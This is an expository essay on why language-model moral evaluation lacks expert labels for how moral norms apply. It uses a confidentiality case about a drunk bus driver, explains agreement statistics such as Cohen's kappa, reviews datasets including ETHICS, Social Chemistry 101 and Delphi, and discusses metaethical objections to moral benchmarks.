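# Why language-model evaluation lacks expert-labelled data on how moral norms apply

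## Values, norms and what a labelled example contains

Researchers test the moral judgement of large language models much as they test arithmetic or medical knowledge. They use benchmarks, which are sets of cases with a method of scoring. People label each case with an answer, a step called annotation, and researchers score the model's answers against theirs. Most moral benchmarks record what people care about or which verdict they give on a case. Very few have someone trained in ethics record which moral rule governs the case, which facts make the rule apply or set it aside, and how the verdict follows.

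People already take moral advice from language models, and a model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason may get the next case wrong. The philosopher Joshua May and researchers at Google DeepMind argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current tests do not prove moral competence. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports their view that public trust depends on "showing how and why a model responds to a moral scenario". Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the lack of good reference data on moral norms as the first of three gaps in the field.

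### One changed fact

A friend tells you in confidence that he drinks before driving a school bus. His employer later asks whether you know of any concerns about him. In a second version of the case, he drinks only at weekends, when he doesn't drive the bus, and everything else is the same.

A moral norm is a principle that requires, permits or forbids something under stated conditions. The norm in this example is to keep secret what a friend tells you in confidence. According to one account by the philosopher Sissela Bok, summarised in Lee's *Four Arguments for Confidentiality*, a pledge of silence creates an obligation because whoever makes it gives up part of his own freedom of action. The weekend version is easy because the employer has no claim on information about the friend's Saturdays, so you keep it to yourself.

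In the first version you gave the same pledge, but hardly anyone would think it settles what to do. Bok's principle allows for this, because it is a duty to protect confidences "under certain circumstances" (quoted in Lee, *Bok on Confidentiality*). In *Can Lawyers Be Trusted?* (1990), Bok observes that a lawyer's guarantee of confidentiality mostly causes no trouble, and that conflict starts when keeping the secret risks harm to other people.

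Some professions write the exception down. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, covers a case very close to the bus driver's in its *Confidentiality* guidance on patients who are unfit to drive. A doctor who learns that such a patient is still driving should first make every reasonable effort to persuade him to stop. If that fails and the doctor judges that his refusal exposes others to a risk of death or serious harm, the doctor should promptly give the relevant medical facts to the licensing agency, having tried to tell the patient beforehand. The guidance doesn't bind a friend, but it spells out the limit of a confidentiality norm in actual use, and that limit falls between the two versions of the bus case.

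A defeater is a fact that stops a norm from settling a case it would otherwise settle. The term comes from the study of defeasible reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. The premises support the conclusion, but further information can overturn it. "He told me in confidence, so I should keep quiet" is an example. The philosopher John Pollock separated rebutting defeaters, which give a reason for the opposite conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case.

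An ethicist could put the bus driver's drinking under either heading. Perhaps the promise keeps its force but the children's safety outweighs it, or perhaps a promise to hide a danger to children never had any force. The verdict is the same either way, but if the promise still counts for something, you should probably warn your friend first and tell the employer no more than necessary. The GMC's procedure fits the first reading better, since under it the doctor hears the patient's objections and looks for the smallest intrusion that will do.

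In the bus-driver pair, the hour at which the friend drinks is a morally relevant feature, unlike the colour of the bus. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) loosely describes such features as the aspects of a situation that reasonably ought to bear on what to do. The pair changes a relevant feature, so the answer ought to change too. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues ran the converse test. They added irrelevant matter (unrelated anecdotes, extra details, old chat logs) to 1,000 short cases and checked whether eight models still picked out substantially the same features. The models did, although the number of features they listed often changed.

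A model could pass a test of that kind by overlooking the drinking both times. Kilov and colleagues therefore rely on earlier comparisons with human answers to establish that models do well on the clean cases. A pair of cases that differ in one relevant fact would reveal the oversight directly, but someone has to confirm that the changed fact matters and explain why.

### Predicting judgments and deriving them

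Kierans and colleagues divide the evaluation of moral reasoning into two problems. Let *q* be a moral question, such as whether to tell the employer, *j* a judgment on it, and π a population of people. The value problem is to predict

P(*j* | *q*, π),

the distribution of judgments that π would give on *q*. Suppose 85 per cent of some population would tell the employer in the first version and 15 per cent would not (the figures are invented). A model that predicts 85 and 15 has solved the value problem for that question and that population, by whatever route it reached the numbers.

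In the norm problem, a model receives a question *q* and a normative theory *T*, a theory of what makes acts right or wrong. The model must produce a judgment *j* and a justification *r* that validly derives *j* by applying the principles of *T* to the morally relevant features of *q*.

As Kierans and colleagues point out, a model can solve either problem without solving the other. It might match the 85 and 15 because it has absorbed many similar surveys, yet have no valid *r*. It might also derive its answer flawlessly from a theory but still be far from the population's view. If the theory says nobody may ever break a promise, the correct output in the drunk bus driver case is silence, which most people would reject. That output is correct given *T*, so it is a theory-relative label, and whoever assigns it need not believe the theory.

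Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, make a related point with an analogy from mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would credit it with mathematical competence. The analogy holds only in part, because mathematicians agree on how to show that the popular answer is wrong, whereas ethicists have several rival theories. Kierans and colleagues avoid this problem by making *T* an input, but that leaves open who decides what *T* implies.

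Their main example of the two problems occurring together is the care/harm dimension of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a handful of "foundations". Questionnaires based on the theory measure how far a respondent treats signs of harm as morally important. Caring about harm is a moral value, a broad concern that does not by itself determine what to do. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist might all score high on care but reason differently about how to act. The utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone affected, the Kantian holds that using a person merely as a means is wrong whatever the total, and the virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do.

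A utilitarian and a Kantian would probably agree about the drunk bus driver, but they could disagree about the weekend version. The utilitarian might multiply the small chance that the drinking spreads into the working week by forty children, weigh that against one man's job, and conclude that you should tell. A Kantian who regards the promise as binding would keep quiet. A care score cannot distinguish these two respondents, let alone show whether either has applied the theory properly. Kierans and colleagues add that fairness has the same problem, because equality, equity, proportionality and procedural justice all engage the fairness foundation and can call for different ways of dividing the same goods.

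The word "validly" in the formal statement needs care, because adding a premise to a deductively valid argument never removes its conclusion. In the bus case, adding "before driving" does remove the conclusion "keep quiet". Snoswell and colleagues face the same difficulty, since they also ask for a valid argument from features through reasons to a sensible conclusion.

There are two ways to repair the definition. One is to write the exceptions into the norm ("keep confidences unless silence exposes others to a risk of death or serious harm"), which makes the derivation ordinary deduction. The other is to keep the norm short and use a logic in which a conclusion stands until a defeater turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing scientific laws with exceptions, gives a reason to doubt the first repair: nobody can list every exception, because many have not yet come up and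 some are hard even to imagine.

Bok's essay shows the difficulty in a real code. The American bar's Model Rules, as they stood when she wrote, let a lawyer reveal a client's planned crime only if it was "likely to result in imminent death or substantial bodily harm". She reports that critics asked about deaths that are not imminent, continuing child abuse, and fraud that ruins investors. The wording is also hard to apply to the bus driver. Any single trip after a few drinks will probably end safely, so serious injury is arguably not "likely", and the driver's lawyer might have had to stay silent where the GMC would have a doctor speak. Both professions wrote down their exceptions, yet they still seem to disagree on this case. An annotator who works from written exceptions applies whichever threshold the drafters chose.

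### The layers of a label

A label on a case can be a single word or include everything an expert would need to defend that word. The table shows five possible layers of a label for the two versions of the bus case, where the question is whether you may tell the employer.

| Layer | He drinks before driving | He drinks only at weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant features | He told you in confidence; he drives children after drinking; the employer can take him off the route and has asked | He told you in confidence; he is sober whenever he drives; the employer has asked |
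| Norm engaged | Keep what a friend tells you in confidence | Keep what a friend tells you in confidence |
| Defeater | Silence leaves children at risk of death or serious injury | None on the facts given |
| Verdict | Telling is permissible, and probably required | Telling is impermissible |
| Justification | The confidence favours silence, but it does not settle a case in which silence exposes others to grave harm that a word to the employer could prevent | The confidence binds, and his drinking endangers nobody in the employer's care, so the norm settles the case |

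Many datasets would keep only the fourth row, which loses a lot of information even here, where both verdicts are easy. A model might apply only one norm, that one must not lie to employers. In the first version, the answer "no, I know of no concern" is a lie, so the model reveals the secret. In the weekend version, the same answer is arguably true, so the model gives it and keeps the secret. It gets both verdicts right without taking the children into account. The justification layer would expose this, as would a third case in which the friend drinks before driving but the employer never asks, so the danger remains but keeping the secret doesn't require a lie.

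The verdict row involves a choice between "permissible" and "required", and professional sources disagree about which one fits. Bok records that critics of the lawyers' rule thought it bizarre that the exception merely permitted disclosure. *Bioethics for clinicians*, a Canadian series for physicians, says that disclosure without consent "may be permissible or required" when others are at risk of harm. The GMC says the doctor "should" disclose. A dataset that offers annotators only "permissible" and "impermissible" merges these positions, so the ethicists who label it will appear to agree more than they do.

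"None on the facts given" is a necessary hedge. If the friend drinks heavily until late on Sunday and drives at seven on Monday, the weekend version starts to look like the other version. Readers of short cases usually assume that anything the writer left out is absent, but an annotator who assumes this may label the same text differently from one who doesn't. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues make identifying missing information a task in its own right. They ask the respondent to identify the relevant features, weight them, give a reason for each, combine the reasons into a judgment, and finally say what further information would help.

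Their scheme has no separate place for the norm or the defeater. Weights can capture some of this information, since an outweighed promise is one with a smaller weight than the children's safety. They are less suited to recording that a promise had no force to begin with, because a weight of zero would not distinguish that promise from a feature that never mattered, and the promise plainly does matter in the weekend version.

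### Reference labels and agreement

A benchmark's builders score a model against a reference label, also called the ground truth. In moral datasets this label is usually a human judgment, although the term "ground truth" suggests a fact about the world. Kilov and colleagues (2026) call human judgment the best available proxy when there is no ground truth to consult. It is disputed whether there is anything for the proxy to approximate, and Snoswell and colleagues think moral ground truth is out of reach except in extreme cases.

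Dataset builders normally write guidelines, have two or more annotators label the same items independently, and measure how often the labels match. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) that if annotators produce consistently similar labels, we can infer that they understand the guidelines similarly and will keep applying them that way. If the labels are not consistently similar, either some annotators are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material.

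Raw agreement flatters the annotators, because two people labelling at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agreed. P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. The numerator is their agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance they could have reached.

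Say two ethicists each judge the same 100 cases permissible or impermissible. Each calls 70 of them permissible, and they agree on 80 (60 permissible, 20 impermissible, with the other 20 splitting evenly). By chance both would say "permissible" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the cases and "impermissible" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so P_e is 0.58. Then

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

The ethicists reached about half of the agreement available beyond chance. This is "moderate" on a widely used scale from 1977, though James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, notes that the scale's thresholds are not universally accepted. James also recommends reporting confidence intervals, and the interval here is wide. With 100 cases, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.34 to 0.71, which runs from "fair" to "substantial" on the same scale.

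Kappa depends heavily on the mix of labels. If two ethicists agree on 80 of 100 cases and each calls 90 permissible, the agreement expected by chance (P_e) is 0.82 and kappa is about −0.11, which is worse than chance. With an even split of labels, the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of 0.60. Artstein and Poesio describe a case in which 95 per cent of the items belong to one category. Chance alone then yields 90.5 per cent agreement, so annotators who agree on 90 per cent have done slightly worse than chance. A moral dataset made up almost entirely of plainly wrong acts is likely to produce similarly low kappas even when annotators agree on most items, so a kappa is hard to interpret unless the label proportions are reported with it.

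The larger limitation is that kappa doesn't measure whether the shared answer is right. If the two ethicists above reversed every verdict, they would still agree on 80 cases, P_e would still be 0.58, and kappa would still be 0.52. At most one of these two sets of labels can be mostly correct, and kappa cannot show which. Artstein and Poesio note that two witnesses to the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. James warns that even experts, if they are a homogeneous group, may agree closely while amplifying the biases they share. If a builder recruited both ethicists from a single school of thought, kappa would probably rise without anyone learning more about the cases.

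A low kappa is also ambiguous. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, propose also checking whether each annotator gives the same item the same label over time. If annotators contradict their own earlier labels as well as each other's, the item is probably very hard or ambiguous, or the annotation is poor. If each annotator is consistent but they still disagree with each other, the labels likely reflect different views that may be equally valid. However, even an ethicist can be consistently mistaken, and repeating the question will not reveal the mistake.

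Agreement on one layer of a label is weak evidence of agreement on the others. Two ethicists might give the same verdict on every case in a set, for a kappa of 1, while one thinks that danger outweighs a promise and the other thinks that it cancels the promise. Their kappa on the defeater layer could be close to zero. Benchmark builders could compute kappa separately for each layer if annotators chose from fixed categories. For written justifications, someone must first sort the answers into types, which requires a common list of norms and defeaters. No such list is in general use, and Kierans and colleagues found that each new benchmark uses its own.

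## What existing moral datasets label

Snoswell and colleagues conducted the largest review of how researchers test the morality of language models. Between March and July 2025 they searched academic databases, then used two AI search tools to find papers they had missed. Two people screened the results for empirical tests of models published since 2020. The team then read the full texts and checked both the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, until, after six rounds, they found nothing new. The final set had 69 papers, 34 of them from 2024.

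Of the 69, 52 compare the models' judgments with a reference standard. Artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems appear in 37, and only 14 use cases from real life. All but one ask for a verdict, 33 also ask for a justification, and 27 assess how good the reasoning is. Only 10 check whether a verdict is reasonable, meaning within an acceptable range even if it doesn't match a reference answer. The team would like to see more of these checks because they have doubts about moral ground truth.

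So matching verdicts is the normal way to test a model. The survey is less informative about how rare expert labels are, because it doesn't report how many of the 52 reference standards came from experts. Its one example of an expert standard is a set of eight medical-ethics vignettes, the smallest dataset it mentions. The largest has over 97,000 variants of the trolley problem.

### An audit of nine benchmarks

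Kierans and colleagues looked at fewer benchmarks but asked a question closer to the one here. They marked nine benchmarks "yes", "no" or "partial" in five columns. Two columns cover whether a benchmark assesses moral values and whether it engages normative theories. The other three cover what they call evaluation infrastructure, which consists of a shared vocabulary of norms, evaluation of the reasoning a model writes out, and moral salience, or whether the model has to work out which features of a case matter.

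No benchmark fully meets the vocabulary criterion, so none meets all three infrastructure criteria. Eight of the nine get a "no" in the vocabulary column, and the other, a method by Rao and colleagues that gives a model written ethical policies to apply, gets a "partial". Results are better in the reasoning column, where MoralLens, MoReBench and PhilosophyBench get a "yes".

A "no" for shared vocabulary is hard to avoid, though, because a vocabulary is shared only once several benchmarks use it. The first team to write a list of norms would fail this criterion however good the list was, so the column describes the field rather than individual datasets.

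The other entries depend a good deal on who assigns the marks. Kierans and colleagues give no rules for assigning them, report no second coder, and don't explain how they chose the nine benchmarks they call representative. The LLM Ethics Benchmark gets a "no" for engaging normative theories, although it defines moral reasoning partly as applying principles. ETHICS, a dataset whose sections are named after moral theories, gets a "yes", although its labellers mostly didn't have to apply a theory. Another reader could defend the opposite mark in both cases. The table is a useful expert opinion, not a measurement, and the datasets mostly support it.

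### Crowd workers and their verdicts

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the ETHICS dataset, which has more than 130,000 examples, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote most of the scenarios after passing a qualification test. Other workers relabelled them, and the team discarded scenarios with low agreement. Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The team kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95 per cent of them agreed.

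This filter gives clean labels, but it removes many of the cases where norms collide. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, and the team deliberately sets aside the exception of a firefighter who breaks in to save someone. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, also excludes examples on which the evaluators disagreed. Hendrycks and colleagues separately collected about 1,000 contentious cases to test whether models could tell that people disagreed about them. Those cases are labelled only as contentious, with no explanation of why people disagreed.

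The deontology section of ETHICS comes close to labelling defeaters. Workers wrote requests, such as "Could you walk my dog now?", along with reasonable and unreasonable excuses for refusing. A reasonable excuse is that the dog went out half an hour ago, and an unreasonable one is that the neighbours don't walk their dog. But the label records only whether an excuse is reasonable. If the excuse is that the dog is sick, the label doesn't show whether the illness outweighs the request or cancels it.

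The utilitarianism section is further from its theory. Workers ranked pairs of scenarios by how pleasant a typical American would think they were for the person in them. A utilitarian needs estimates like these, but then has to add up the effects on everyone and compare the available acts. A model could rank every pair correctly without adding up effects or comparing acts.

Unlike ETHICS, *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) includes the norms themselves. Crowd workers read everyday situations, taken from sources such as Reddit and an advice column, and wrote "rules of thumb" that each join a judgment to an action, as in "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". The dataset contains 292,000 of these rules for 104,000 situations. The paper presents the rules as descriptions of what people expect. One person may hold several that conflict, and the dataset does not label which should take precedence,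 so an ethicist would still have to decide which of the candidate norms governs a case.

It is also hard to find out whose norms these are, because the public dataset includes no demographic information. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses 400 of the rules, each labelled by 50 people, and the researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for that information.

The best-known use of these labels was in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), in which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a model, Delphi, to predict moral judgments. They merged Social Chemistry, part of ETHICS and three other datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million items. The collection draws on far fewer separate human judgments, because the team turned each rule of thumb into several items by rephrasing it as a question, adding context or negating it with semi-automatic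 rules. Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules of thumb account for about 1.45 million of the items.

Delphi matched the crowd's labels on 92.8 per cent of unseen examples, against 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 given no examples. These figures are historical, but Delphi's errors are still informative. It labelled practising drums okay at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It labelled genocide wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues suggest that innocuous phrases which usually accompany good actions could flip the model's answer. In the terms of the previous section, Delphi treated job creation as a defeater of the norm against genocide. Its training labels recorded the verdict on each case but seldom recorded which added facts could change it and why.

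The Moral Machine experiment of 2018 collected even narrower data, people's preferences between outcomes in dilemmas about self-driving cars. According to Kierans and colleagues, the researchers found consistent patterns in how people traded off these outcomes. But someone who would spare a child over an adult might be counting years of life or following a rule about protecting children, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

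### Is average opinion a standard?

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to Delphi and the method behind it. They argue that such a model can at best reproduce what its labellers would have said at the time. They contrast this with a famous contest in which the average of many guesses came very close to an ox's weight, which anyone could check on a scale. Moral questions can't be settled that way, and majorities can be badly wrong. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on their judgments could inherit that prejudice.

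They also found that many of the labels aren't moral judgments. For example, Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is sensible health advice. Mixing the two makes it harder to know what a high score means.

Jiang and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper by distinguishing the claim that people think abandoning babies is bad from the claim that abandoning babies is bad. They say their data support only claims of the first kind. They point out that the World Values Survey has reported common moral views since 1981 and isn't meant to tell anyone what to think. Talat and colleagues had also objected that a model trained on conflicting judgments would be an incoherent guide to ethics. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together, a method known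 as reflective equilibrium, but they admit that Delphi doesn't do this revising itself.

The comparison with a survey seems right for the Norm Bank but less convincing for Delphi. A survey reports that 70 per cent of respondents disapprove of something, whereas Delphi answers "it's wrong". A user could easily take that as advice, although the team warns against doing so. The team also scored Delphi against the majority vote, which they acknowledge is a prescriptive choice. Under this scoring, a model loses marks for giving the minority's answer, however good the minority's reasons.

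Jiang and colleagues mention that a believer in objective moral truth could hope that averaged judgements approach it, as averaged guesses approach the number of marbles in a jar. That hope is weak for this dataset, because averaging cancels errors only if people err in different directions. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) describes the annotators as mainly educated, white crowd workers in the United States, so they probably share some of their mistakes.

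The 2025 paper gives a better reason to use crowd labels, which is that they leave less room for the researchers' own moral views. Expert labels would lose some of this advantage, since somebody has to choose the experts. But even by the Delphi team's account, the labels record what a group of people judged. They were not meant to show whether those people applied the right norm correctly.

### Newer data from lay people

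More recent datasets address some of these complaints without using experts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreement that ETHICS filtered out. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. The dilemmas come from posts made in the second half of 2024 on the same kind of Reddit forum that ETHICS used. A language model rewrote each post to remove the forum's style, and the team kept only the 7.2 per cent of rewrites that the model never recognised as forum material. Each judgment pairs a binary verdict with a written rationale.

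This is almost purely the value problem, with Reddit commenters as the population. The team collected as many judgments of each dilemma from each model as there were from humans, then compared the shares that found the behaviour acceptable. For the GPT models tested, including GPT-4o mini and o1, the model's share differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. Pooling several models reduced the difference to 22 points. The difference was small where people agreed and rose to 30 points or more where people were almost evenly split.

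Sorting the rationales into values loses most of what they say. The team used 60 values, and found that the models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6 per cent of all the values they mentioned, against 35.2 per cent for people. This shows that the models drew on a much narrower range of values, but not how they or people applied them. In one of the team's examples, someone asks whether it is okay not to pay for a brother's graduate school, and a commenter replies, "You have a greater obligation towards your kids". The reply ranks one duty above another. Coding it as "care" would lose that ranking, and a commenter who thinks family duty requires paying for the brother might well get the same code.

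Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) study context directly in *Morality is Contextual*. Their system, COMETH, uses 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. The actions come from three rules in the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality (do not kill, do not deceive, do not break the law). The team produced the scenarios with GPT-4 and rewrote them by hand. They then recruited 101 participants, split them into six groups, and asked whether they blamed, supported or were neutral about what each character did. The published example is consistent with a group of 17, a small sample for estimating a distribution over three answers.

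COMETH then groups the scenarios for one action that drew similar spreads of answers, and starts a new group when a scenario's spread is too far from every existing one. A language model describes what the scenarios in each group have in common, as yes-or-no features, and the system learns how strongly each feature predicts membership. With these features, COMETH predicted the majority answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the same kind of model prompted directly for a judgment. Random guessing among three answers would get 33 per cent, so the baseline was very poor. The models were also fairly small open ones.

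The result does show that lay judgments contain usable information about context. But features are selected for how well they predict answers, and a feature can predict answers well without being a good reason. In the team's worked example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. The system marks the feature "armed attacker" as present, though the farmer is the only person described as having a gun. If the armed attacker is the stranger, the farmer may be defending himself, and if it is the farmer, he may be a murderer. COMETH can use the feature without identifying the attacker, but anyone applying a norm about self-defence would have to identify him first.

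### The same verdict on different grounds

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested how much a matching verdict reveals about the reasons behind it. They took 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each section, and had three people from a pool of five relabel each one. For three of the sections, the annotators also chose the grounds for their judgments from a fixed list. In the commonsense section, for example, an annotator who judged an act wrong picked one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and gratitude. These principles derive from W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. Seven language models did the same task.

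Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict as the human majority on 88 to 89 per cent of items, but their reasons differed more from people's. In the deontology section, people most often classified excuses as irrelevant to the duty (37.9 per cent of the time), while these three models most often classified them as "morally wrong" (57.0 per cent). In one item, the question is whether you're supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and the excuse is "No because I stole this car". Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three human annotators called it irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't cancel the toll, while all the models called it morally wrong.

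The annotators had to choose one status for each excuse, which may have exaggerated the difference, since "I stole this car" is surely both irrelevant and an admission of wrongdoing. People also disagreed with each other about principles. The team measured this with Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of principles that both annotators chose by the number that at least one of them chose. In the deontology section, the overlap was 0.265 between two people and 0.235 between a person and a model. In the commonsense section, it was 0.420 and 0.350. By this measure, models agreed with people only slightly less than people agreed with each other. The systematic shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is better evidence of a real difference than the low overlap between people and models.

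The study's kappas also need careful interpretation. The three models' kappas are about 0.85, higher than the human annotators' 0.755, although the raw agreement rates are almost the same (0.88 to 0.89 against 0.881). Under the kappa formula, the models' figures imply a chance agreement rate of about 22 per cent, when it should be near 50 for a choice between two labels. This is probably because the calculation pooled different pairs of labels from the five sections. With the chance rate implied by the human figure, the models' kappas would be roughly 0.77.

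Even with these caveats, the study shows a serious problem with verdict-only labels. A model that rejects the toll-booth excuse because theft is wrong gives the right answer, but that reason doesn't help with an irrelevant excuse that involves no wrongdoing. In another item, the excuse is that the dog doesn't need a walk soon because it had one yesterday. All the human annotators rejected this as irrelevant. Several models oddly rejected it as morally wrong, and one accepted it. As Machidon and colleagues stress, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, so these results don't prove how the models reason. But verdicts alone wouldn't show that some models rejected the excuse for a different reason than the annotators did.

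Verdicts can also fail to distinguish between moral theories. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, point out that Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian would agree with that ranking, but so would a deontologist who thinks both acts are wrong.

The human majority could still be wrong about the grounds. The annotators had broadly Central European backgrounds, and the team doesn't claim they cover the full range of philosophical expertise. "Irrelevant" looks like the better answer in the toll booth case, but the study has no expert label to confirm it.

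### Why researchers reuse psychological questionnaires

Despite these limits, researchers often use Moral Foundations Theory, which measures what people care about. Kierans and colleagues think convenience explains much of this choice. Psychologists have already validated the questionnaires, and the categories are few and well defined. A researcher can give the same items to people and models and compare the answers. Normative ethics has competing theories and no standard format or agreed instrument, so a team that wants to test norm application has to build nearly everything first.

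The mistake is to measure values and report the result as moral reasoning. Kierans and colleagues' example is the LLM Ethics Benchmark (2025). Its definition of moral reasoning includes applying principles to reach justified conclusions, but its scoring depends on patterns in the moral foundations. Such a score has the same limit as the care score in the bus-driver example. This is a failure of construct validity, meaning that the test doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure.

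A study by Nunes and colleagues (2024, also discussed by Kierans and colleagues) gives some evidence that the gap matters in practice. The researchers gave models a questionnaire about abstract moral concerns and a set of short cases based on the same theory. The models' answers were consistent within each test, but their abstract commitments conflicted with their judgments on the concrete violations. If a model's stated concern for fairness doesn't predict its verdict on an unfair act, it is unlikely to show whether the model can derive that verdict from a principle.

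The questionnaires are useful for describing a model's outlook. Fraser and colleagues gave several to Delphi and found that it ranked care and fairness highest and that its answers broadly mirrored the views of the groups its annotators came from. They explicitly declined to assess whether those answers were morally correct, and they don't present the results as a test of competence.

It is unclear how common the mistake is. Snoswell and colleagues found Moral Foundations Theory in only 9 of their 69 papers (13 per cent), though that was more than any other framework. They excluded some papers that focused narrowly on alignment or on moral and cultural identity, so the share across all research on models' values could be higher. Existing moral datasets rely more on crowd verdicts and invented dilemmas than on questionnaires.

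### What is scarce

Moral opinions and written norms are plentiful. Crowd workers have written hundreds of thousands of rules of thumb, and philosophers have been writing down principles for much longer. There is also some expert input, in the eight medical vignettes and in the scoring criteria that philosophers wrote for MoReBench.

None of the datasets described here is a shared set of cases in which people trained in ethics have labelled how norms apply under different moral theories. Kierans and colleagues found no such resource either. Each label in such a set would name a theory and fill in every layer of the bus-driver table under that theory, from the relevant features to the justification. Different benchmarks could then use the same labels and the same list of norms, so their scores could be compared.

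## Arguments over whether moral cases have correct labels

One explanation for the missing dataset is that nobody could build it. If moral cases have no correct answers, an ethicist's label is only another opinion. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) conclude that a benchmark for ethics is impossible, and their argument applies to labels from experts as well as crowd workers.

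### The metaethical objection

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. The core of LaCroix and Luccioni's argument has five steps:

1. A benchmark needs a ground truth.
2. A benchmark for ethics therefore needs moral facts, and its builders need some way of knowing them.
3. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral facts.
4. Builders may not take for granted a claim that experts still dispute.
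5. So builders may not claim that their benchmark measures how ethical a model is.

To support the third step, they cite emotivists, who think a moral claim expresses an attitude and is no more true or false than a cheer. They also cite error theorists, who think moral claims are meant to state facts but never do, because there are no objective values. On either view, an ethicist who labels a case "permissible" hasn't given it a correct label.

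LaCroix and Luccioni report that common machine-learning datasets contain 3.3 per cent labelling errors on average. Someone could work out that figure by looking at the pictures again, but nobody could do the same for a moral dataset without taking sides on which moral judgements are correct.

The five steps only limit what builders may claim. To show that benchmarking is impossible, LaCroix and Luccioni argue that it fails whether or not there are moral facts. If there are none, a benchmark has nothing to score answers against. Even if there are some, a system in the real world can meet endlessly many situations, and no dataset covers them all. They call this the long tail problem and stress that a rare mistake in a moral situation can do serious harm.

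The long tail argument would also count against testing cars and diagnostic systems, which people do even though roads and diseases have long tails too. Incomplete coverage limits what you can infer from a high score about untested cases, but it doesn't make any label in the dataset wrong.

The other half of the argument is too quick, because there could be something to score answers against even if there are no objective moral facts. Law is a human convention, yet an exam question about whether a contract is void has a correct answer under English law. Some of the anti-realists LaCroix and Luccioni cite think morality is a convention too. If they are right, a label could be correct relative to that convention. Even an error theorist can agree that a theory which forbids all promise-breaking requires silence about the drunk bus driver, much as an atheist can agree about what canon law forbids.

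Step 4 is also too strict. Arithmetic benchmarks work even though philosophers dispute whether numbers exist, because people agree on the sums. Agreement about cases seems to matter more than agreement about metaphysics, and people widely agree on some moral cases. An error theorist would presumably want as much as anyone to correct Delphi's answer that genocide is okay if it creates jobs.

Their objection to one kind of test is much stronger. Philosophers design moral dilemmas so that theories and intuitions conflict. In one trolley case you can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, and in another you can stop it only by pushing someone off a footbridge. Some utilitarians would act in both cases, a Kantian would at least refuse to push, and most people surveyed would act only in the first. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley to think about abortion through a case on which readers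 had fewer prior opinions. Anyone who uses such a case as a test item with one right answer misunderstands its purpose. This objection applies to the many existing tests that use artificial dilemmas, but not to the bus driver's case, which nobody designed to make the theories disagree.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics. They argue that values are plainly relative, so researchers would have to state whose values they mean. This change would push the field further towards the value problem, which already gets most of the attention. Their recommendation also suggests a reply to their own argument, because if it makes sense to score a model relative to a group's values, it should make sense to score one relative to a stated moral theory.

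### Reasonable disagreement

Snoswell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without denying that there are moral facts. They start from what the political philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, in which informed, reasonable people hold different moral views. They think most moral problems above a certain level of complexity produce this kind of disagreement. Getting a single label from people who disagree requires combining their judgments, but different methods give different results, and there is no neutral way to choose among them. They conclude that ground truth is unattainable in moral evaluation, except in extreme cases.

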